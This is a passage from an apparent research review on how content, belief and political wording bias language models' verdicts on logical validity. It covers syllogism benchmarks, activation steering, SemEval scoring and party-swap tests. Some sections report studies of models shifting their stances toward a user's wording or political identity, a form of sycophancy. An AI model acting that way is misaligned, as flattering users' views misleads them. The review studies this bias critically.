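| Qwen3 4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 81% | 98% |
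| Qwen3 8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 91% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 87% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87% | 97% |

Chain of thought made all ten models more accurate and reduced the content effect in nine. In Qwen3 32B, where the effect was already small, it stayed the same even though accuracy rose by about five points.

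*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) reports no clear benefit from chain of thought in 14 models. But the instructions told the models both to think step by step and to respond with exactly one word, which may have left many of them no room to reason in writing.

On average, these 14 models were 10.81 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. Part of that gap arises because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear strongly biased by belief even though it ignored the content.

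Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted only 16% of valid arguments and had the largest gap, 46.9 points. Its general tendency not to answer "valid" would produce about 43 of those points. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids the problem because it compares valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with invalid ones.

The four strongest models in Poddar and colleagues' study, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps of less than two points. This result is more secure because models that are at least 99% accurate make too few errors for a large bias to go undetected. It also fits the toy model's prediction about stronger reasoners.

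### How a model represents validity and truth

To find out why belief affects verdicts on logic, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Such a list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded this point just before the model gave its verdict. They then averaged the points for arguments the model was about to call valid, averaged those for arguments it was about to call invalid, and subtracted:

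validity direction = average for "valid" − average for "invalid"

In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements were true. The same subtraction, with "true" and "false" in place of "valid" and "invalid", gave a plausibility direction. Both directions reflect the models' answers, including the wrong ones.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It is nearly always close to 0 for two random directions in so large a space, but it was 0.48 to 0.64 for the validity and plausibility directions in Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B. Moving a model toward "true" therefore also moves it partly toward "valid".

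The two tasks share much of their vocabulary and both require one of two answers, which alone could have made the directions similar. As a check, the researchers found directions for whether a request is harmless and for whether a word names a broader or narrower category than another, using the same hierarchies of dogs, flowers and so on. Their similarities to the validity direction were all between −0.17 and 0.13, so shared words and a two-way choice are not enough to explain the overlap. The overlap could still reflect a general sense of "correct" that also applies to sums, for example. A control task with arithmetic would help test this.

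The researchers then changed the activations while a model was judging an argument. They added the plausibility direction if the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it if the model was about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than 75% of the verdicts in at least one layer. In the other, Qwen3 4B, it reversed about half. Adding or subtracting the validity direction also changed the models' judgments of whether statements were true.

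This is causal evidence that changing how true a model represents a conclusion to be can change its verdict on validity. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because an experimenter can push activations further than any real conclusion would. The published results of this test also cover only the validity and plausibility directions, so they don't show how many verdicts an unrelated direction of the same length would reverse.

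The overlap helps predict behavior. Across 57 combinations of model and instructions, the content effect rose by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because it was about as large with chain of thought as without it, while the content effect was much smaller. Written reasoning may give the model stronger evidence about the logic, which then outweighs the influence of belief. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this question open.

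The researchers suggest that the overlap comes from training data in which most valid arguments also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A plausible conclusion would then be a sign that an argument is valid. As an invented example, suppose a model reads equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, and 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones have true conclusions. An argument with a true conclusion is then valid 61% of the time, and one with a false conclusion only 11%. The researchers did not test this explanation on training data.

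### From dogs and cats to politics

These experiments support the belief explanation for conclusions like "Some dogs are cats". The words in these conclusions have no political associations, and the same few words appear in both true and false ones. The models' verdicts change with whether the conclusion is true.

A model can be nearly certain that no dogs are cats, but it may be much less certain of a political conclusion, such as that immigration raises wages. A weaker belief should bias its judgment of validity less, just as Keller and colleagues' participants showed a smaller shift for politics than for plain facts. The model might also represent a political claim it favors as popular, or as something a certain kind of writer would say, rather than as true.

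Nobody seems to have measured whether the validity direction overlaps with a direction for political side or wording. Gubelmann and Karray's test on partisan conclusions measures models' verdicts, not their activations. If left-associated wording moved a model's activations toward "valid" even when the conclusion was no more believable, believability alone would not explain the shift.

### Removing the push toward "valid"

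Bertolazzi and colleagues also used activations to reduce the bias. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions and subtracted the average over all the truth questions. The resulting vector, a list of numbers, represents the difference between judging validity and judging truth. Adding 1.5 times this vector to one layer while the model judged validity should make it treat the question more purely as one of logic.

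In Qwen2.5 32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and in Qwen3 14B from 0.213 to 0.043. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 32B rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. The researchers chose the layer by comparing how well the method worked in each, so the improvement might be smaller on new arguments. The vector removes an influence that comes from truth, so if political wording affected verdicts in some other way, the vector might not reduce that bias at all.

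### Translating an argument into logical notation

Another remedy uses the language model only to translate the argument into logical notation. An ordinary computer program then checks whether the argument is valid. Several teams took this approach in Task 11 of SemEval 2026, a workshop where teams compete on shared language tasks. The simplest part of the task was to judge whether English syllogisms were valid. Other parts added irrelevant premises or used 12 languages.

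The organizers scored each system on both accuracy and content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, explain the calculation. Let A be the accuracy, in percent, on arguments that are valid (V) or invalid (I) and have a plausible (P) or implausible (U) conclusion. Then

C₁ = ½ (|A_VP − A_VU| + |A_IP − A_IU|)

C₂ = ½ (|A_VP − A_IP| + |A_VU − A_IU|)

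CE = ½ (C₁ + C₂)

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

For the four accuracies of Qwen2.5 32B above, C₁ and C₂ are both 34.81, so CE is also 34.81. The score is 81.62/4.58, or about 18, compared with 100 for a perfect system.

CE is the task's measure of content effect, but C₂, one of its components, also reflects a general tendency to answer "valid". Suppose a system is right on every valid argument and on 90% of the invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion is plausible. C₁ is zero because plausibility makes no difference, but C₂ is 10, so CE is 5. The system would score only 34 despite being 95% accurate.

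Kartáč and colleagues also show that the measure is unstable on small tests. The English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 in each of the four groups. Even if a system is equally accurate on all four groups in the long run, its few errors won't fall evenly across them in any one test. With true accuracy a and N arguments in each group, the average measured effect is about

200 √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

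For a system that is right 98% of the time, this gives 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. One wrong answer out of 191 lowers a perfect system's score from 100 to about 58. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the terms in each argument with the letters A, B and C. A program then checked the result against the list of valid forms. This method reached 100% accuracy and a score of 100 on the English syllogisms. When Gemini judged the same arguments directly, it was right 98.43% of the time, with a measured content effect of 2.13 and a score of 46. An unbiased system with that accuracy would show an effect of about 2.0 on average, so the large difference in score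 is not evidence that belief influenced Gemini's direct verdicts.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 on the English syllogisms by having a program look up each argument's form among the 24 valid ones. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026), a small language model achieved the same score without an outside checker. Shaikh and colleagues trained it on about 23,500 arguments, most of which a program had generated from the 256 classical forms. Some used real nouns and others symbols or gibberish. They balanced the data so that arguments with plausible conclusions were no more likely to be valid than those with implausible ones. Extra penalties for bias made no difference on this part of the task because the model already scored 100 without them. But training on so many examples of the same forms may not help with other kinds of argument.

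Small models without such training needed more help. Kartáč and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in several arrangements on 500 arguments.

| Who translates | Who gives the verdict | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Language model | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Language model | Language model, from the formulas | 79.22% | 20.21 |
| Language model | Theorem prover | 95.83% | 2.28 |

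The improvement came from the theorem prover, a program that searches for a formal proof. Without it, the model did worse with formulas than with plain sentences. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also used small models without a prover and trained them on a mixture of ordinary and logical language. Its best model had less content bias but scored only 27.80.

Translation can introduce errors. In an example from Muhamad and colleagues, a premise about some housecats becomes one that begins with "All". A program that checks the translated version cannot detect the error. The choice of notation also affects accuracy. In an early comparison, Gemini's accuracy was 92.10% on the original sentences, 98.95% with simple syllogisms in letters and 77.48% with a different logical notation.

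For political arguments, it would also matter whether the notation keeps the original words. Kartáč and colleagues' formulas use ordinary words as names, so a formula about birds still contains the word "bird". This may be why the model's content effect persisted after the translation. A formula about the water charge could likewise contain "illegal immigrant", and a language model judging it could still react to the term. Muhamad and colleagues use letters instead, which would remove the political term before the argument is judged. Wording could then affect the verdict only by changing the translation.

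## Tests that swap the party and keep the logic

A more direct way to test for political bias is to swap the parties in an argument and keep its logical form the same. Gubelmann and Karray did this with arguments about American and Swiss politicians. Theirs seems to be the only published test of political bias in how models judge validity. The table shows four versions of one of their formal arguments, slightly shortened.

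| | Favors the Republican | Favors the Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat. Harris is a Democrat and Haley is a Republican. Therefore, Haley is a superior politician to Harris. | Every Democrat is a superior politician to every Republican. Harris is a Democrat and Haley is a Republican. Therefore, Harris is a superior politician to Haley. |
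| Invalid | Every Republican is a taller politician than every Democrat. Harris is a Democrat and Haley is a Republican. Therefore, Haley is a superior politician to Harris. | Every Democrat is a taller politician than every Republican. Harris is a Democrat and Haley is a Republican. Therefore, Harris is a superior politician to Haley. |

Changing "superior" to "taller" makes the argument invalid because a taller politician need not be a better one.

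In the material arguments, a speaker gives a reason for a preference. One speaker thinks the Republican Party is more competent on the two issues that matter most to them, undocumented immigration and foreign policy, and therefore prefers Haley to Harris. If "more competent" is changed to "less competent", the reason no longer supports the preference. Gubelmann and Karray gave each party issues on which its own voters consider it more competent, so the left-leaning arguments use other issues, such as abortion and healthcare. The material arguments for the two sides therefore differ in their issues as well as their names.

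Half the arguments on each side are valid. Some versions name Donald Trump and Joe Biden, contain a negation or reorder the sentences. Others include an irrelevant premise, "the sun rises every day". The full set has 192 formal and 192 material arguments. The researchers used three differently worded instructions and put 0, 8 or 32 solved examples in the prompt. Two of the three instructions for formal arguments told the model to ignore the content. The examples were valid equally often for both parties, so they gave the model no reason to treat party as a cue.

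This produced 3,216 test items in English. A German set of the same size used two Swiss parties, the left-wing SP and the right-wing SVP. The researchers tested 16 model configurations: six open models, each at two levels of numerical precision; OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; and two open models with extra training on German.

### What the bias score measures

In the first section's invented example, Gubelmann and Karray's bias score had the same size as the verdict shift. A short derivation shows why. For one political side, let TP be the number of valid arguments a model calls valid, FN the number of valid ones it calls invalid, and FP the number of invalid ones it calls valid. The model answers "valid" TP + FP times, while TP + FN arguments really are valid. The difference is

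(TP + FP) − (TP + FN) = FP − FN

So false positives minus false negatives is the number of arguments called valid minus the number that are valid. With N arguments per side, the score is

bias = [(FP − FN) for the right − (FP − FN) for the left] / N

Both sides have the same number of valid arguments, so that number cancels out, leaving the share of right-leaning arguments called valid minus the share of left-leaning ones.

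In the paper's example, a model makes 100 false positives and 30 false negatives on 1,000 right-leaning arguments, and 150 and 45 on 1,000 left-leaning ones. The score is (70 − 105)/1,000, or −3.5%. If 500 arguments on each side are valid, the model calls 570 (57%) of the right-leaning arguments valid and 605 (60.5%) of the left-leaning ones. It favors the left by 3.5 points, but it is less accurate on left-leaning arguments (80.5%) than on right-leaning ones (87%).

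The content effect formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues gives the same quantity when half the arguments are valid. Let v be the share of valid arguments a model calls valid and i the share of invalid ones it calls valid, so that its accuracy on invalid arguments is 1 − i. With left-leaning in place of plausible and right-leaning in place of implausible, the formula becomes

CE = ½ [(v_left − v_right) + (i_left − i_right)]

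In a balanced set, the share of all arguments called valid is ½(v + i) for each side. The difference between the two sides is exactly CE, the bias score with its sign reversed. This lets us compare the effect of politics with the effect of plausibility.

| What differs between the arguments | Models | Verdict shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Party favored, no examples | 16 configurations, average | 6 |
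| Party favored, 8 examples | 16 configurations, average | 3 |
| Party favored, 32 examples | 16 configurations, average | 4 |
| Plausibility, direct answer | Qwen2.5 32B | 35 |
| Plausibility, direct answer | Ten models, average | 23 |
| Plausibility, chain of thought | Ten models, average | 5 |

The political effect is much smaller than plausibility's effect on direct answers, but about the same size as plausibility's effect after a chain of thought. The second comparison may be fairer for the test without examples, because Gubelmann and Karray let the models write as much as they liked before giving a verdict. In the test with examples, the models may have been more inclined to answer immediately, because the examples showed only an argument and its label. The two studies also used different models, instructions and arguments, so the table compares the effects only roughly.

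### How far the verdicts moved

The next table shows the English results. Positive numbers mean shifts toward the left. The table leaves out the lower-precision versions of the six open models, which mostly gave similar results. The last column is based on a test of all the English verdicts together.

| Model | Accuracy, 32 examples | Shift, no examples | Shift, 8 examples | Shift, 32 examples | Significant? |
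|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86% | 4 | −2 | 4 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 2 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 5 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B, German-trained | 85% | 9 | −2 | −4 | No |
| Llama 3 8B, German-trained | 75% | 6 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71% | 4 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 9 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
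| Mistral 7B | 60% | 10 | 12 | 9 | Yes |

Eleven of the 16 configurations shifted toward the left by a statistically significant amount, and none did toward the right. The weakest judges shifted most, as the toy model of cue learning predicts. GPT-4o shifted almost not at all, but with 32 examples it made so few mistakes that its shift could not have exceeded about 4 points even if every mistake had favored the left. Harder arguments might have exposed a bias.

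The significance test probably overstates the certainty of these results. It treats roughly 9,600 verdicts per model as independent, although they come from only 384 arguments, each judged repeatedly under different instructions and in three runs. If a model always gave the same argument the same verdict, none of the 11 results would be significant. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between these two cases, and comparing each argument with its swapped partner might reduce it. The agreement among models is more convincing than any single result, though the models all judged the same arguments and could have reacted to the same flaws.

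Adding examples did not steadily reduce the bias. Gubelmann and Karray infer from the increase between 8 and 32 examples that more examples would make the problem worse. A single increase is weak evidence for this, especially since the shift toward the left grew in only seven of the 16 configurations.

The irrelevant premise about the sun had a much larger effect than politics. An extra premise can't make a formally valid argument invalid, but models tended to reject arguments that contained this one. They accepted only about 20% of such valid arguments when given no examples and about 60% when given 32. With 32 examples, they accepted an average of 85% of all valid English arguments, which implies about 93% of those without the extra premise. The premise therefore lowered acceptance of valid arguments by roughly 33 points. Some philosophers hold that the premises of material arguments should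 be relevant, but the effect was much the same for formal arguments.

In German, the average shift was 3 points toward the left without examples, 1 point toward the left with 8, and 1 point toward the right with 32. However, the German arguments have serious flaws, at least as printed in the paper's appendix. Two of the 12 valid formal patterns have their left and right labels reversed, another compares SP politicians with SP politicians, and another has a premise that contradicts its conclusion. Several invalid patterns replace "schlechter" (worse) with "schlichter" (plainer), a one-letter difference that a model could take for a typo. With 32 examples, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 31% of the invalid German arguments, compared with 3% of the English ones. The lack of a steady direction in German is therefore weak evidence that models are impartial about Swiss politics.

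### Chess players and poker players

Gubelmann and Karray also replaced the politicians with chess and poker players, such as Magnus Carlsen and Phil Ivey, to test whether models favor other groups in the same way. Without examples, the 14 configurations favored chess players by an average of 7 points, slightly more than they favored the left in the political test. With 32 examples, this fell to 1 point. The researchers take this as evidence that political bias is more firmly rooted in the models than the bias toward chess players.

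But the average of 1 point combines large shifts in opposite directions. With 32 examples, Llama 3 70B favored poker players by 10 points and Gemma 2 27B favored chess players by 8. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 5.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the same 14 configurations on the political arguments. Individual models were about as biased about games as about parties. The main difference was that most models leaned the same way on politics.

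It is also unclear whether the chess and poker scores cover the whole set, as the paper's discussion implies, or only invalid formal arguments, as their caption indicates.

### Whether words or beliefs caused the shift

In most of the formal pairs, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contain the same words in a different order. Both mention Democrats, Republicans and the two politicians. A model that was more likely to answer "valid" whenever "Democrat" appeared would therefore treat both versions alike, so a reaction to single words can't explain different answers within these pairs. A model could still have learned a more complicated cue, such as "Democrat" followed by "superior".

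The belief explanation fits better. A model that leans left may find it more believable that Harris is the better politician, and so accept the argument more readily. This could also explain why the bias was larger on formal arguments (5 points) than on material ones (3 points). The formal conclusions usually state that one politician is better or worse, while the material ones only report whom the speaker prefers, which a model has less reason to disbelieve. Gubelmann and Karray had expected the opposite result, because the quality of a material inference can depend on the speaker's perspective, and they attribute what they found to shallow heuristics.

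The writer explanation remains possible too, since an argument that praises Democrats probably comes from someone who supports them.

Two flaws in the English formal arguments could also have increased the shift. One right-leaning invalid argument assumes that every Democrat is taller than every Republican and concludes that Harris is not superior to Haley. The left-leaning version should make Republicans taller, but it keeps the same premise and concludes that Haley is not superior to Harris. A model that treats "taller" as "better" would accept the left-leaning version and reject the right-leaning one, even with no political preference. This pattern makes up a twelfth of the formal arguments on each side, so a 30-point difference in acceptance between the two versions would add 2.5 points to the formal shift.

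The other flaw is the order of the names. The premise about party membership always names the Democrat first. The conclusion repeats that order in four of the six left-leaning formal patterns but only two of the six right-leaning ones, which may make the left-leaning arguments easier to follow. The order is balanced in the material arguments. These flaws might account for some of the difference between formal and material arguments, but they can't explain the 3-point shift on the material ones.

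The study provides little evidence about ideological vocabulary, because swapping the parties also changes whom the conclusion favors. Some arguments contain contested vocabulary, but the researchers did not vary it separately, and one right-leaning argument uses the left-associated term "undocumented immigration". They also did not change the training data, so their results can't show how the models acquired the bias.

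### Whether newer models would do better

All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. More general tests suggest that a rerun could still find some bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of how biasing features, such as the order of the answers being compared, affect models' verdicts. GPT-4o changed an average of 8.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. The median for five models from 2026 was 9.7, so the newer models were no less biased overall.

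More accurate judges tend to be less biased within a given test. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest of eight models changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest family. Accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts correlated at −0.96, though this figure comes from a single dataset.

The belief explanation also requires a model to find one side's claims more believable, and some chatbots from 2026 do rate Democratic presidents' actions more highly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) had five chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, score 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days. They rated each action's long-term benefit to the US population from −5 to +5. The average was +2.65 for actions under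 Obama, +2.04 under Biden, −0.67 in Trump's first term and −2.95 in his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order.

These scores don't prove bias, because the administrations did different things, which a fair judge could rate differently. Vasilyev also asked for consequences, which have nothing to do with validity. To test for party bias, Vasilyev would have had to attribute the same action to presidents of different parties.

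### Names and parties in other judgments

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) found that changing only the politician's name in a sentence can also change how models classify the sentiment toward that politician. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 political sentences and tested seven models. Anonymizing the names halved the bias without reducing performance, according to *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by CEA-List, the research institute behind the study. The same method could show how much of the shift on Gubelmann and Karray's arguments depends on the politicians and how much on the parties.

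Party labels can have a similar effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people labeled political statements as positive, negative or neutral. People had been biased only by the names of extreme parties, but the models were also biased by the names of center-left and center-right parties. However, knowing the party can legitimately help to interpret an ambiguous statement.

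A source's identity can reverse a model's response. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement without a source and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. Its response may therefore have reflected how well the statement fitted its supposed source rather than whether the statement was right. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, an article about the same research, recommends asking a model each question twice, with and without the source.

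Judgments of longer arguments are harder to interpret because many features vary at once. *Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (2023) studied how models rate argument quality in political debates and attributed at least part of the unequal treatment to confounding features. Grading studies control some of these features but have not tested whether an argument's political side affects its grade. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that writing style affected the grades that two open models gave, and that the effect differed sharply between objective and subjective tasks.

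*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) bears more directly on the writer explanation. GPT-4o scored argumentative essays and also tried to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. When it made a guess, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, and its scoring was more biased when it correctly identified a writer as non-native. This is consistent with the model's idea of the writer affecting the score, but the writers who are easiest to identify as non-native may also use the most unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly.

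## Tests that change only the political wording

Swapping the parties in an argument also changes whom it favors, so testing vocabulary alone requires keeping the subject fixed and changing only the terms. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did this with policy questions in their POLI-SHIFT dataset. They tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country.

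Each combination had five matched pairs of questions in each of two formats. One pair consists of two statements that the UK should give Ukraine military assistance. The first refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". In the multiple-choice format, the models rated their agreement from 1 to 5. In the open format, they answered a question in up to 50 words, and a panel of three of the ten tested models scored the answer on the same scale.

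The effect of wording is the average stance with one side's terms minus the average with the other's. A positive number means the model's stance moved toward the side whose terms appeared in its input. Seven of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and the last three in the table are closed.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, open answer | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, open answer |
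|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
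| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

Changing the terms moved stance by an average of 0.74 points, a little under a fifth of the scale's range. Every model's stance moved in the expected direction in both formats.

The researchers also counted reversals, where the two answers in a pair fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. These occurred in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice pairs. GPT-6 Luna reversed its stance in 20.9% of them, while neither Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nor Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in more than 0.9%. On open answers, the rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which of the three scoring models the researchers used.

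### Premises and terms

The last two columns of the table come from a second test, which changed the premise of a question. Its average effect was larger, at 1.14 points, but it is a weaker test of vocabulary because the two sides' items make different claims. A person could consistently believe both the claim in one multiple-choice item, that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the claim in another, that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from Americans.

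The scoring makes this a problem. Agreement with the second kind of statement counts against the first side, so a rating of a becomes a stance of 6 − a. A model that gives both statements a 4 gets a stance of 4 from one and 2 from the other. That is a two-point effect, although the model has not changed its mind about anything. On average, the open-weight models gave the two kinds of statement 4.29 and 2.47, so the measured effect is

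4.29 − (6 − 2.47) = 0.76

In about a fifth of the combinations, these models agreed with both sides' statements on average, and those cases accounted for 38% of the effect. Swapping terms avoids this problem because both versions propose the same policy, so a general tendency to agree cancels out.

Premises moved stance more than terms did only in open answers, by 1.55 points on average against 0.55. In multiple choice, terms had the larger effect, 0.92 against 0.73. One of the open questions with premises is how immigration depresses wages, and a model that simply answers it will sound as if it agrees with the premise.

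Even swapped terms can differ in meaning. "Unprovoked invasion" includes a claim about who started the war, which is a reason to send aid, while "special military operation" omits it. A careful reader might therefore support aid more strongly after reading the first version. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reviewed pairs proposed by a language model but did not test whether readers take the two versions to mean the same thing.

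The choice of terms had the smallest effect on the immigration topic, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control. Perhaps the immigration terms differ less in literal meaning. If so, the pair used in the water-charge arguments may be among the weaker markers. Models' stances on immigration could also be harder to shift than their stances on the other topics.

### A change of stance and a mistake about validity

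A test can't mark a model right or wrong on whether Britain should arm Ukraine. A model that agrees more with one wording may be flattering the user or responding to a real difference in meaning, and its score can't show which. Each water-charge argument, however, is either valid or invalid, so if a model calls one valid with "undocumented migrants" and invalid with "illegal immigrants", one of the verdicts must be wrong.

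POLI-SHIFT therefore shows that political wording affects what models say about policy. The models never judged an argument, so we can't tell from these results whether the wording also affects their verdicts on validity. They might be swayed by a user's wording on policy and still ignore it when asked about logic.

Another reason not to treat the stance results as evidence of a learned cue is that the models moved toward whichever side's terms they read. If they did the same with arguments, they would accept more of both left-worded and right-worded ones. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20 more of every 100 invalid arguments in each vocabulary. Its accuracy falls, but its verdict shift is zero. If the model had learned to associate one side's vocabulary with correct answers, it should accept arguments in that vocabulary more readily than arguments in the other.

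One result may reflect such an imbalance. Compared with neutral questions from national election surveys, one side's wording shifted stance by 0.74 points (coincidentally the same figure as before) and the other side's by 0.23. The larger shift was toward the side that models also favored when the user was described as liberal. But these averages combine the effects of terms and premises, and the survey questions were not neutral versions of the same items, so the difference could come from the questions themselves.

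A political term may also affect a model's answer by revealing something about the user. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the question unchanged and added a short user biography, models' stances for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of users' stated opinions from that of their political group. Across 13 models and 450 policy dilemmas, a model that yielded easily to a stated opinion did not necessarily yield to a group label. A term like "illegal immigrants" hints at both the user's opinion and their group, so two models could react to it equally strongly for different reasons.

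### Leading questions with a right answer

Wording can also make models answer incorrectly when a question has a correct answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on legal, financial and medical cases that experts had labeled. In one case, a customer wants to take a national chain to small claims court and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct label is "courts", but a question to the model might suggest "consumer" instead.

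With neutral wording, the models chose the correct answer from four options 55% to 62% of the time. The next table shows their accuracy when the question suggested an option without giving a reason.

| Model | Question suggests the right option | Question suggests a wrong option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
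| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |

Larger models followed the suggestion less in every family. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than its smaller counterpart when the suggestion was right, because it relied on suggestions less. This resembles the toy model of cue learning, in which a better judge relies less on the cue.

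The study's most dramatic result is less informative. Kim and colleagues also gave credit for a case only if a model answered every version of it correctly, and no model did this for any case on yes-or-no questions. But each case had at least 54 such questions, and a model that was right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right about once in a trillion cases. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one question is whether the small-claims case is a courts question "based on" the customer's dissatisfaction with the store. "Yes" counts as wrong because the dissatisfaction is a poor reason for the label, even though the label is right.

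The models had to answer in a few words, with no chain of thought, so written reasoning might have reduced the effect. A leading question also suggests an explicit answer, whereas a political marker in the water-charge arguments could mislead a model in the same way only if the model had learned to connect the marker with "valid".

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested a subtler change in wording, the tone of the question. The questions were about social groups, and the facts given didn't settle the answer, so the right choice was always "Unknown". On average, eight models showed about twice as much stereotyped bias when the question had a negative tone. The researchers then had each model consider the question in the opposite framing, write itself guidelines for fairness and revise its answer. This reduced the difference between framings by 92%.

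A similar procedure could ask a model to restate an argument in the other side's vocabulary before judging it. It is uncertain whether this would work as well. On questions where "Unknown" is always right, a model can improve its score just by becoming more cautious, but a model judging validity can't rely on caution because rejecting a valid argument is also a mistake.

### Comparisons with people

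When a question has no right answer, researchers can also compare models' responses with people's. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* repeated four experiments from 2013 to 2016 on how people form political opinions. The original studies had 8,558 participants. The replication gave ten models the same information and questions, with a target of 3,574 responses from each.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how people and the model ranked the experimental conditions by average support for a policy. Tau is the share of pairs of conditions that both ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders, with a slight adjustment for ties. It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for no relationship. The values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and none counted as strong.

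Failing to match people doesn't make the models worse reasoners. The people in these studies often moved toward their party's position, and a model without a party has no such position to follow. A model that ignored party endorsements altogether would not match those people, but it would be fairer than they were.

The results on argument strength are more closely related to validity. One experiment presented arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on immigrants who arrived as minors. The original researchers had classified each argument as strong or weak. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed signs of rating the strong arguments above the weak ones on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act.

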